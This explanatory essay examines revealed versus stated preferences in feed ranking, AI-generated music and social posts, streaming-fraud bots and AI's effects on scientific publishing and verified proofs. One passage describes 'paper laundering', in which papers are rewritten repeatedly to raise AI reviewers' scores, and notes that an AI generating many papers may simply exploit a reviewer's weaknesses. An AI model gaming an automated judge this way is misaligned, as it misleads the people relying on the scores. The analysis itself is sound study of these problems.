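For a lot of what people do online, a click or a full viewing is probably better evidence of what they want than a questionnaire. Someone with a leaking tap searches for a video, watches it to the end and doesn't search again. They knew what they needed, and they found out within minutes whether they had got it. Someone choosing a clip by a comedian they have watched for years also knows what they want and can quickly tell whether they got it. The audit of Twitter did find that, overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the site's ranking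 chose.

Clicks are weaker evidence of what people want when they have to click before they can judge, as with misleading headlines. Engagement is even weaker evidence when it expresses dislike. A person who replies to an insult may want to see fewer insults, but the ranking formula can't represent this unless the person also clicks "not interested". Clicks also don't measure harm to other people or harm that appears only later. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults easily distinguished the content that tends to draw engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should prioritize.

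Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. Such a feed might be bad for a democracy even if people sincerely want it.

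The result was better when the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favor of the less hostile one. It might also improve with more than 20 tweets to choose from, since half of the 20 came from the engagement ranking.

Platforms already have a slower check on their rankings. They test changes on some users and measure retention, the share still using the service weeks or months later. Someone who regrets every evening spent on an app may eventually delete it. Milli and colleagues expected this check to work fairly well, and predicted that Twitter's ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and angrier, and anger rose the most.

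Retention is a weak check because people have other reasons to stay, such as friends who use the same app. It is also hard to trace someone's departure to a particular insult, while their reply to that insult shows up immediately. The Bluesky users who enjoyed the less toxic feed more might also have stayed longer, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks.

Subscriptions give people a stronger way to object, because they have to decide whether a service is worth paying for. But they can only keep or cancel the service as a whole. In the streaming example, the first subscriber pays to hear the folk singer and might cancel if the singer gave up music. The pool would then lose half its money because a musician who had been getting a tenth of it quit.

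The service could instead divide each subscriber's $7 according to what that subscriber played. The folk singer would then get the fan's full $7. Each of the fan's plays would be worth 35 cents, and each of the other subscriber's 180 plays of rain would be worth about 4 cents.

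## How much attention does AI-generated content win?

Recordings of rain were always cheap to make, and AI has made almost every other kind of music cheap too. But a streaming service may receive thousands of AI-generated songs that nobody hears. AI's share of uploads, its share of what a platform shows, and its share of what users choose to play, watch or read can all be very different.

A high share of uploads shows only that AI content is cheap to make. If AI content also makes up a large share of what people are shown, it is getting through the ranking software, but people may still scroll past it. Headline writers often confuse these measures. Many of the figures also come from companies that sell AI detectors and benefit when people worry about AI content.

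### Nearly half the uploads and few of the streams

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures on AI-generated music. Since January 2025 it has run incoming tracks through its own detector, which looks for traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. The figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so a song that somebody wrote and sang over an AI-generated backing normally wouldn't count.

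The table's figures for January 2025 and April 2026 come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), those for November 2025 from Deezer (2025), and those for January 2026 from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share gives total uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks gives the last column.

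| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

So far, AI music seems to have added to the supply of music without replacing other music. But the published figures are rounded, so a small decline in what musicians upload might not show up in them.

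By July 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and on the busiest days in June they made up more than half of all uploads. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the same daily number for October, so growth may have slowed.

AI's share of streams is far smaller. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, usually because software was playing the songs to collect royalties. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer's lower fraud estimate of up to 70% would put it at 0.3% to 0.9%.

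Fraud accounts for 85% of the streams of AI tracks, not 85% of the tracks. Suppose a service has 100 AI tracks. Nobody plays 90 of them, fans play nine of them 15 times in total, and a bot plays the last one 85 times. Then 85% of the streams are fraudulent, but only one track is part of a fraud. Most AI tracks never get a single stream, so the 85% figure can't show why people uploaded them. Deezer says the main reason is to commit fraud, which may be true.

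Deezer estimates that its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. About 95,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, so the detector could wrongly flag up to nine or ten of them daily. These mistakes hardly affect the statistics, but they could hurt the musicians whose work is flagged. The error rates are Deezer's own, and it has licensed the detector to other businesses since January 2026.

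### Why the low share isn't a clean test of demand

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks this way. Listeners mostly have to search for these songs or get a link to them. Deezer credits its own measures for keeping consumption low, so the figures don't show that listeners heard AI music and rejected it.

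A better test would be to recommend AI songs and songs by equally unknown human musicians to randomly chosen listeners, and record which ones they played again. Deezer's figures instead compare AI's share of new uploads with its share of all streams, including streams of decades-old songs. New music by unknown people probably also gets a much smaller share of streams than of uploads.

In July 2026, Deezer began deleting AI tracks that people had tried to profit from with fake plays, and AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. This could make later figures harder to interpret, because removing unplayed songs raises the average popularity of AI tracks even if people don't listen to them any more than before.

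### How bots turn songs into royalties

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to collect more than $10 million in streaming royalties, largely on AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, the scheme worked roughly like this:

1. Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of songs with the help of the head of an AI music company.
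2. He put them on the streaming services under a large number of invented artist names.
3. He opened thousands of listener accounts using email addresses bought in bulk.
4. Software running on rented computers played his songs through these accounts all day.
5. He spread the plays across his catalog so that no single song would look suspicious.
6. The services counted the plays and paid him from the same pools that pay other musicians.

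Smith had worked out the income in 2017, before he had the AI songs. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, and he expected half a cent per play:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,307 a day

That comes to about $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, so the scheme would still be very profitable if each one cost $10 a month to run.

The difficulty was avoiding detection. If one song by an unknown artist suddenly gets 661,440 plays a day, the streaming service will probably investigate. The same plays spread over 100,000 songs come to fewer than seven per song. AI supplied enough songs to spread the plays this thinly, and it didn't matter whether anyone would enjoy them. Fraud like this can flood a service with uploads without any demand from listeners.

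Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments, which protects other musicians' share of the pool. Fake streams it doesn't detect still count as listening, so the estimates of genuine listening above could be too high.

Websites also have trouble telling people from software. Web traffic from AI overtook traffic from people for the first time in spring 2026, according to the internet company Cloudflare (Fortune, 2026). Much of the AI traffic is presumably legitimate, as when an assistant looks something up for its user. But an advertiser paying for page views still needs to know whether a person saw the ad.

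### What TikTok shows

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing tools, opened one new TikTok account and manually sorted the first 500 videos it was shown. It counted 294 of them (59%) as AI slop. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, it had counted 104 of 500 (21%). Some of the difference may be due to the spread of AI video between the two tests.

Kapwing describes slop as careless, low-quality content that people distribute to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion. Its sorting rule was looser and included any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. A carefully made AI science animation could therefore count as slop, while an AI video that looked real would count as human-made. Kapwing gives no error rate for its sorting.

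A single account is also a very small sample of users, even if it received 500 videos. TikTok chooses a new user's first videos partly by location and language, then adjusts to what that person watches, so someone in another country might have seen a very different selection.

The company also sorted a separate sample of 10,742 videos from the pages TikTok displays for popular tags in 20 categories. In the children's category, 1,147 of 2,000 videos (57.4%) counted as slop, including 97 of the 100 under the tag #cartoonkids. The share was 35.0% for science and education, 33.8% for health, 1.6% for fitness and 1.3% for fashion.

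One explanation is that AI videos do best where viewers can't easily judge them. Someone looking for clothes probably wants to see them on a real person, but a three-year-old can't tell that a counting lesson is wrong. Kapwing found a video in which Sesame Street characters miscount the cookies on the screen. Its comments were full of meaningless strings of letters, which Kapwing says raise a video's visibility, so a video like this can rank well without teaching children to count.

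Complaints may also push AI posts up the rankings, as angry replies can on X. Kapwing quotes a BBC journalist who observed that comments attacking an AI post often get far more likes than the post itself.

### How much of LinkedIn is AI?

Pew Research Center's data on the open web is closer to Deezer's upload figures, because it measures the share of pages that appear to be AI-written, not how many people read them. Fortune reports that in a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, a tenth had clear signs of AI writing, whereas five years earlier the share was about 2%. Much of that 2% was probably detector error, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

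Two companies that sell AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, have come closer to measuring what people see. Both offer browser extensions that check social media posts as the user scrolls. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers 1,002,627 posts that Pangram checked for users who agreed to share their results. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million posts that GPTZero checked between February and October 2026.

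The table shows the percentage of posts that each company's detector classified as AI. Pangram's figures cover April to June and come from a table in The Decoder, while GPTZero's cover July to October.

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all posts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
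| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

Pangram's 41% for LinkedIn covers only long posts, while GPTZero's 42% covers all the posts it checked. Pangram's figure for shorter posts is 30%, so the two companies agree less closely than 41% and 42% suggest. Timing could explain some of the gap. GPTZero's figure rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). LinkedIn announced in May that it would show AI-generated posts less prominently.

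The overall trend is less clear. GPTZero's average went from 10% in February to 19% in July, but the February figure covered three platforms and the July figure covered five (Hutchinson, 2026, *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*). GPTZero had added Facebook, where AI posts are common, and YouTube, where they are rare. Since July the average has stayed between 18% and 19%.

On Reddit, Pangram classified 11.6% of the opening posts it checked as AI-generated and 98.1% of the replies as human. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit sample, so they lowered the overall AI-generated share. But more people probably read the opening posts, so a measure of attention would have to give those posts more weight.

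### Can we trust the detectors?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and a third detector, Originality.ai, on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero didn't mistake any of them for AI, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught almost all the passages that AI wrote from a simple prompt. But when the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

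If p is the true share of AI posts, m is the share of AI posts a detector misses, and f is the share of human posts it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If Pangram missed 10% of AI posts and never flagged a human one, a flagged share of 41% would mean a true share of about 46%. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, the true share would be about 45%. Errors of this size change the estimate by only about 4 or 5 percentage points.

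Detectors could make more errors on social media, where most posts are shorter than Epoch AI's passages of about 500 words by established authors, and many people write in a second language. An audit that Chicago Booth describes is somewhat reassuring, since three commercial detectors had false positive rates below 1% and GPTZero's accuracy stayed at 96% even on short passages. Pangram estimates its own false positive rate at about one in 10,000, but a test on 495 passages is far too small to confirm that.

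The choice of users seems a bigger problem than detector error, because people who install an AI detector aren't typical. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are a lower bound, because these users are more likely to block or mute people who post AI text. But the figures could also be too high, if people install the extension because their feeds are already full of AI text.

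A post can also be AI-written without being slop. An engineer might draft a useful post in Portuguese and ask AI to translate it into English, and a detector might flag the translation. The companies' figures measure how the text was produced, not whether it was worth reading.

They don't measure reading, either. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that the extension saves time "because I definitely won't even open and read those posts", Deccan Chronicle reports. Those posts would still count as seen. Most users have no such warning, so they may read part of a post before deciding it's empty.

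PPC Land describes a study of LinkedIn posts by professionals in which AI-written posts about leadership and inspiration got 75% more engagement on average than human-written ones. Results were mixed across topics, and the study compared posts by different people, who may have had very different numbers of followers.

### What do listeners say they want?

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in 2026. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted labels on all AI music and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service was recommending such music.

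Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Attitudes also depended on how musicians used AI. While 54% found it unacceptable for their favorite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, 45% were comfortable with the artist using it to produce, mix or master one.

This survey shows only what people say, and Deezer had a commercial interest in it. Before the end of 2026, the company plans to add a setting that removes AI music from search results. The number of people who turn it on should be better evidence of how many really mind AI music, although many people never change their settings.

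Deezer also reports that 97% of people in a 2025 blind test couldn't tell AI music from human music. Each person heard two AI songs and one human song. If people had guessed at random on each song, 12.5% would have got all three right. Only 3% did, so they may have done worse than guessing. Perhaps the AI songs were especially convincing, or the human one sounded artificial. Three songs are too few to show how a typical AI track would do.

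It does suggest that some AI music is good enough to pass unnoticed, which makes poor sound alone a less likely explanation for the low number of streams. But people don't listen only for the sound. A fan may follow a singer for years, go to concerts and care what the songs are about, and listeners have no such attachment to a new AI track.

### AI music in people's own playlists

More than 53,000 people joined Deezer in October 2026 and transferred their music collections from other services. Wendel reports that nearly 57% of them had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music without realizing it.

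This is the best sign in Deezer's data that AI music reaches listeners when a service doesn't hold it back. But having one AI song is a very low bar. If a fraction q of all the songs people save is AI-generated, and each person saves N songs independently, the chance that a person has at least one AI song is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If every listener had a collection of 500 songs, only about 0.17% of saved songs would need to be AI-generated for 57% of listeners to have at least one. The true share would be higher if some people had saved a lot of AI songs, and collections vary in size. Still, the figure is consistent with AI music reaching most listeners but taking up hardly any of their listening time.

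### Real hits

Some AI content wins large audiences. In the summer of 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band whose music and pictures were AI-generated, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify. That November, "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so about 3,000 sales were enough to top it.

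Video has produced bigger successes. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* describes Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel that shows an animated monkey in absurd situations. The channel had 2.07 billion views and earned an estimated $4.25 million a year. Some of those views may come from bots or from small children whose parents left the video running, but the total would be hard to explain unless many people enjoyed the videos.

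AI's low average share of listening on Deezer is weak evidence that AI can't compete for attention, because most songs and videos by people also get little attention, while a few take most of the audience. But failures cost less when AI makes them. Suppose an AI video costs $1 to make and one in 5,000 earns $10,000, while the rest earn nothing. Each video then brings in $2 on average, so it makes sense to keep uploading them. Somebody who spends $500 on each video would lose money at the same odds. A platform can therefore fill up with videos nobody watches, even without fraud, because the occasional hits pay for the rest.

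## What happens to science when papers can be produced in bulk?

Scientists can gain from publishing in bulk even if none of their papers is widely read, because each one still adds a line to their CVs. Video makers don't have this incentive, since they earn nothing from videos that nobody watches.

### Papers, citations and the h-index

Hiring committees and funders rarely have time to read everything an applicant has written, so they rely on counts of papers and citations. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines both in one number, the largest h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each.

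Suppose a scientist has five papers with 40, 12, 6, 4 and 1 citations. Four of them have at least 4 citations, but there aren't five with at least 5, so the h-index is 4. A scientist whose only paper has 2,000 citations has an h-index of 1. The index rewards steady output, and one lucky success does little to raise it.

The h-index is also easy to raise. The first scientist could reach 5 with five more citations, one for the fourth paper and four for the fifth. Someone who writes 20 papers and cites all their own earlier papers in each new one will have an h-index of 10, even if nobody else reads them. A database can ignore self-citations, but two friends who take turns publishing 20 papers each, and cite all of each other's earlier papers every time, will both still reach 10.

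### Gaming before AI

Long before chatbots, companies called paper mills sold authorship of ready-made papers, often with invented data, to people who needed publications for a degree or promotion. Other scientists traded citations.

In *Proxy failure in academia*, a commentary on the general account by John and colleagues, Watve (2024) argues that people and institutions in academia make one another's proxy failures worse. A journal's prestige depends on citations, and a scientist's CV depends on the prestige of the journals in it, so an editor who asks for a few extra citations and an author who supplies them both gain. Reviewers may also press authors to cite their papers, and authors may agree in return for acceptance. Universities and funders benefit too, because the numbers let them appear to evaluate people without the effort of reading their work.

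Watve also explains why academia lacks the check that profit places on a company's internal measures. Universities and funders can't see how much sound knowledge a department produces, so they too judge it by papers and citations. Watve's example is type 2 diabetes, where researchers publish a great deal and win awards but have supposedly failed to prevent the disease or reduce deaths. This is too harsh, since some newer diabetes drugs do reduce deaths from heart disease. But clinical trials showed this, and many fields have nothing comparable.

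### How much more do scientists publish with AI?

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three sites: arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

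To detect AI use, the researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They could then estimate what share of the sentences in a newer abstract a language model had changed. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch of text, that word alone suggests that AI changed a quarter of them:

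0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

The method combines this kind of evidence from many words. An abstract counted as AI-assisted if the estimated share was above 10%.

Kusumegi and colleagues then followed 505,350 researchers who had each written at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of that author's first AI-assisted abstract. They compared the change in adopters' monthly output after that point with the change for authors who never had such an abstract. They excluded papers on AI itself, because that field was booming, and the month of adoption, because every adopter had by definition posted something that month.

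| Site | Rise in output after adoption | Extra papers per year (simpler model) | Average papers per author in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

Dividing the third column by the fourth gives increases of about 35%, 40% and 30%, so the gains on bioRxiv and SSRN may be smaller than the main estimates. The comparison is rough because adopters may have started above or below the average.

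The estimated gains in paper output ranged from 23.7%, for arXiv researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, for bioRxiv researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This makes sense if AI saves the most time for people who write in a second language. Some of the extra papers may be good research that used to take too long to write up.

Researchers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and someone having a busy year may both post more papers and be more likely to try a chatbot. If one co-author used AI, the whole team is also counted as using it. In fields where papers most often have a single author, the estimated gain was 25.1%. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size. These researchers were also using models much weaker than today's.

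### When complex prose became a bad sign

Readers have long taken clear but complex writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with a formula based on the length of sentences and words:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.8

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34, and one with 25 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about −4. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

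Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex abstracts were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

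The relationship between complex writing and quality reversed, whereas it would only have disappeared if AI had simply given everyone good prose. Perhaps the most complex AI-assisted papers came from authors who let the model do most of the writing and were just as careless with the research. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. But reviewers may also have recognized the style and marked papers down for it, whatever their content. The data can't separate these explanations because the study uses reviewers' verdicts to measure quality.

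Editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation or university. This would hurt many of the newcomers AI had helped.

The study would be hard to repeat today. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, which leaves few authors to compare the adopters with.

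### Does AI widen or narrow what scientists study?

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect on SSRN could have been due to chance. The works they cited were also about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if language models recommended the same famous papers to everybody. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening more books and newer papers than people who came through Google.

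Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for work that used AI as a research method (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). Most of that work used conventional machine learning from before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Some of this gap probably reflects who had access to AI, although it remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

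Hao and colleagues measured breadth by placing each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measuring how much of the space batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The main reason seems to be that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who use it gather around the same problems. A young scientist who wants a job would do well to join them, even if the field would learn more from someone studying a neglected question.

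The paper describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which is a broader claim than the measurement supports. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could be as broad as ever even if AI papers cluster. The narrowing would matter more if AI methods became the normal way to do research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited on average, though the results depended heavily on how scientists used AI. Papers can bring new ideas into a field and still cluster around the topics with the most data.

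### Twice as many preprints in two years

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. AI speeds up real research as well as the writing of thin papers, so the total can't show how much of the growth is worth having.

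arXiv doesn't put papers through full peer review, but volunteer moderators check that they meet basic standards. It has tightened its rules several times to protect those volunteers. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. In May, 404 Media reports, it announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear evidence that they didn't check an AI's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to make changes.

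Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says a relatively small proportion of authors submit large numbers of low-quality papers and delay everyone else's (Gault, 2026).

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't surprising, because the arXiv authors in Kusumegi and colleagues' study averaged 2.38 papers a year and the new limit allows 24. A better test of the limit would be whether moderators now spend less time on bad papers.

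Avasthi (2026), a scientist who writes about open publishing, objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. With AI agents running analyses overnight, someone might answer in days a question that used to take months, yet three papers in a month now break the rule, however good they are. This criticism is fair, but moderators can't find the excellent papers without reading the submissions, and arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

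### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some real references also fail to match, for example because of errors in reading the file, so they counted only the increase over the failure rate before ChatGPT. In August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in published biomedical papers. At that pace, these collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

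Fabricated references are also becoming more common in the best-checked literature. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found them in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The problem affects even people who study language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

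Authors who cite an invented reference can't have read it, though their paper's result may still be right. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contained only a few invented references, so a handful of fraudsters can't be responsible for most of them. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

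The real references in these papers were also skewed toward prominent authors, which seems to conflict with the finding that AI adopters cite less-known work. But the two studies covered different groups. Many adopters presumably check what a chatbot suggests, while authors who leave in an invented reference probably accept whatever they get.

Software can easily check whether a paper exists, so journals could remove most invented references. They would still have to deal with references to real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. These are much harder to detect, and Zhao and colleagues think they are more common.

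### What is an acceptance worth?

ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 conference and 40,458 for 2027. The extra papers have put pressure on reviewers, as the extra code did at the software company that doubled its pull requests. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the first round of reviews for 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November 2026, at three hours per review.

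They fitted a model to each year's public ratings and simulated which papers the conference would accept if it took the top 32%. In the model, a paper's "quality" is whatever its reviewers tend to agree on, which is the closest anyone can get to measuring actual quality from ratings alone.

| Conference | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two readings of a paper | Accepted papers truly in the top 32% | Top-tenth papers rejected |
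|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of ratings that were "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers bunched around the line between acceptance and rejection. This could mean that there were more middling papers, or that reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores. Reviewers of the same paper didn't disagree more in 2025 than in 2023.

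The share of deserving papers fell sharply in 2027, by 5.4 points, and changes to the review process account for 4.7 of those points. Papers received about three reviews each instead of about four, and reviewers chose from four rating levels instead of six. We can't tell from the data whether AI caused the jump in submissions.

Noisy reviewing also rewards people who submit in bulk. In the 2027 simulation, 22% of accepted papers come from the bottom half of the pool, so a random paper from that half has about a 14% chance of getting in. The chance that at least one of ten such papers gets in is

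1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 78%

A single paper in the top tenth has a 75% chance of acceptance. Ten below-average papers have as good a chance of producing at least one acceptance, if they are typical of the bottom half and their results are independent. Submitting ten was a poor strategy when each took months to write. ICLR now caps submissions at 20 per author, which still allows this.

### When AI writes the reviews

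One response is to let AI do some of the reviewing, as many reviewers already have. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) cites an analysis that classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as AI-generated. Another conference, ICML, had some reviewers promise not to use AI. It put watermarks in the papers to catch those who did, and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, over the violations it found.

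Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers score 60 ICLR papers, and the scores correlated at 0.15 with human scores. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, two human reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper also correlated at 0.15 before discussion. The comparison is loose because the years and samples differ, but it suggests that low agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence against AI reviewers.

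The agreement between AI reviewers is more worrying. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.49, and their reviews were similar even across papers on different subjects. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. If every conference used a few similar models, a paper that scored well with one would probably score well with all of them.

Authors could exploit AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite each paper using its AI review, a process they call paper laundering. Nobody ran new experiments, but AI reviewers scored the rewrites 0.45 points higher on average. Some rewrites may have explained the research more clearly, but an author could repeat the process until the score stopped rising.

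People who receive AI reviews often find them useful. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones in its 2026 round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues note that respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors. An AI that finds a mistake in an equation helps the author even if its scores are easy to raise, but such scores are a problem when they decide which papers are accepted.

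### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the result itself. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, states a theorem and supplies every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules.

For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, because if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel accepts each of these steps. It would reject any argument that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, however well written the argument or famous its author.

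On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

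The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

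If Lean's kernel works properly, any theorem whose proof passes its check follows, as stated, from Lean's axioms and any extra assumptions the author made, which Lean can list. An AI can therefore try a million arguments and keep one that passes, and the proof will still be correct. If it writes a million papers and keeps the one an AI reviewer rates highest, it may only have found the reviewer's weaknesses. The kernel might have a bug that a long search could find, so it is worth running several independent checkers.

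Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the claim would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. So somebody has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, though not the millions of lines of proof that follow.

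A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea of why the theorem is true, and it may not be worth having. Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, another that 3 + 2 = 5, and so on without end, so a university that paid for each verified theorem would soon have billions of trivial ones. The Riemann hypothesis was a good test because mathematicians had long agreed that it was important, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could swap it for something easier. When an AI proposes its own theorems, people still have to decide which ones matter.

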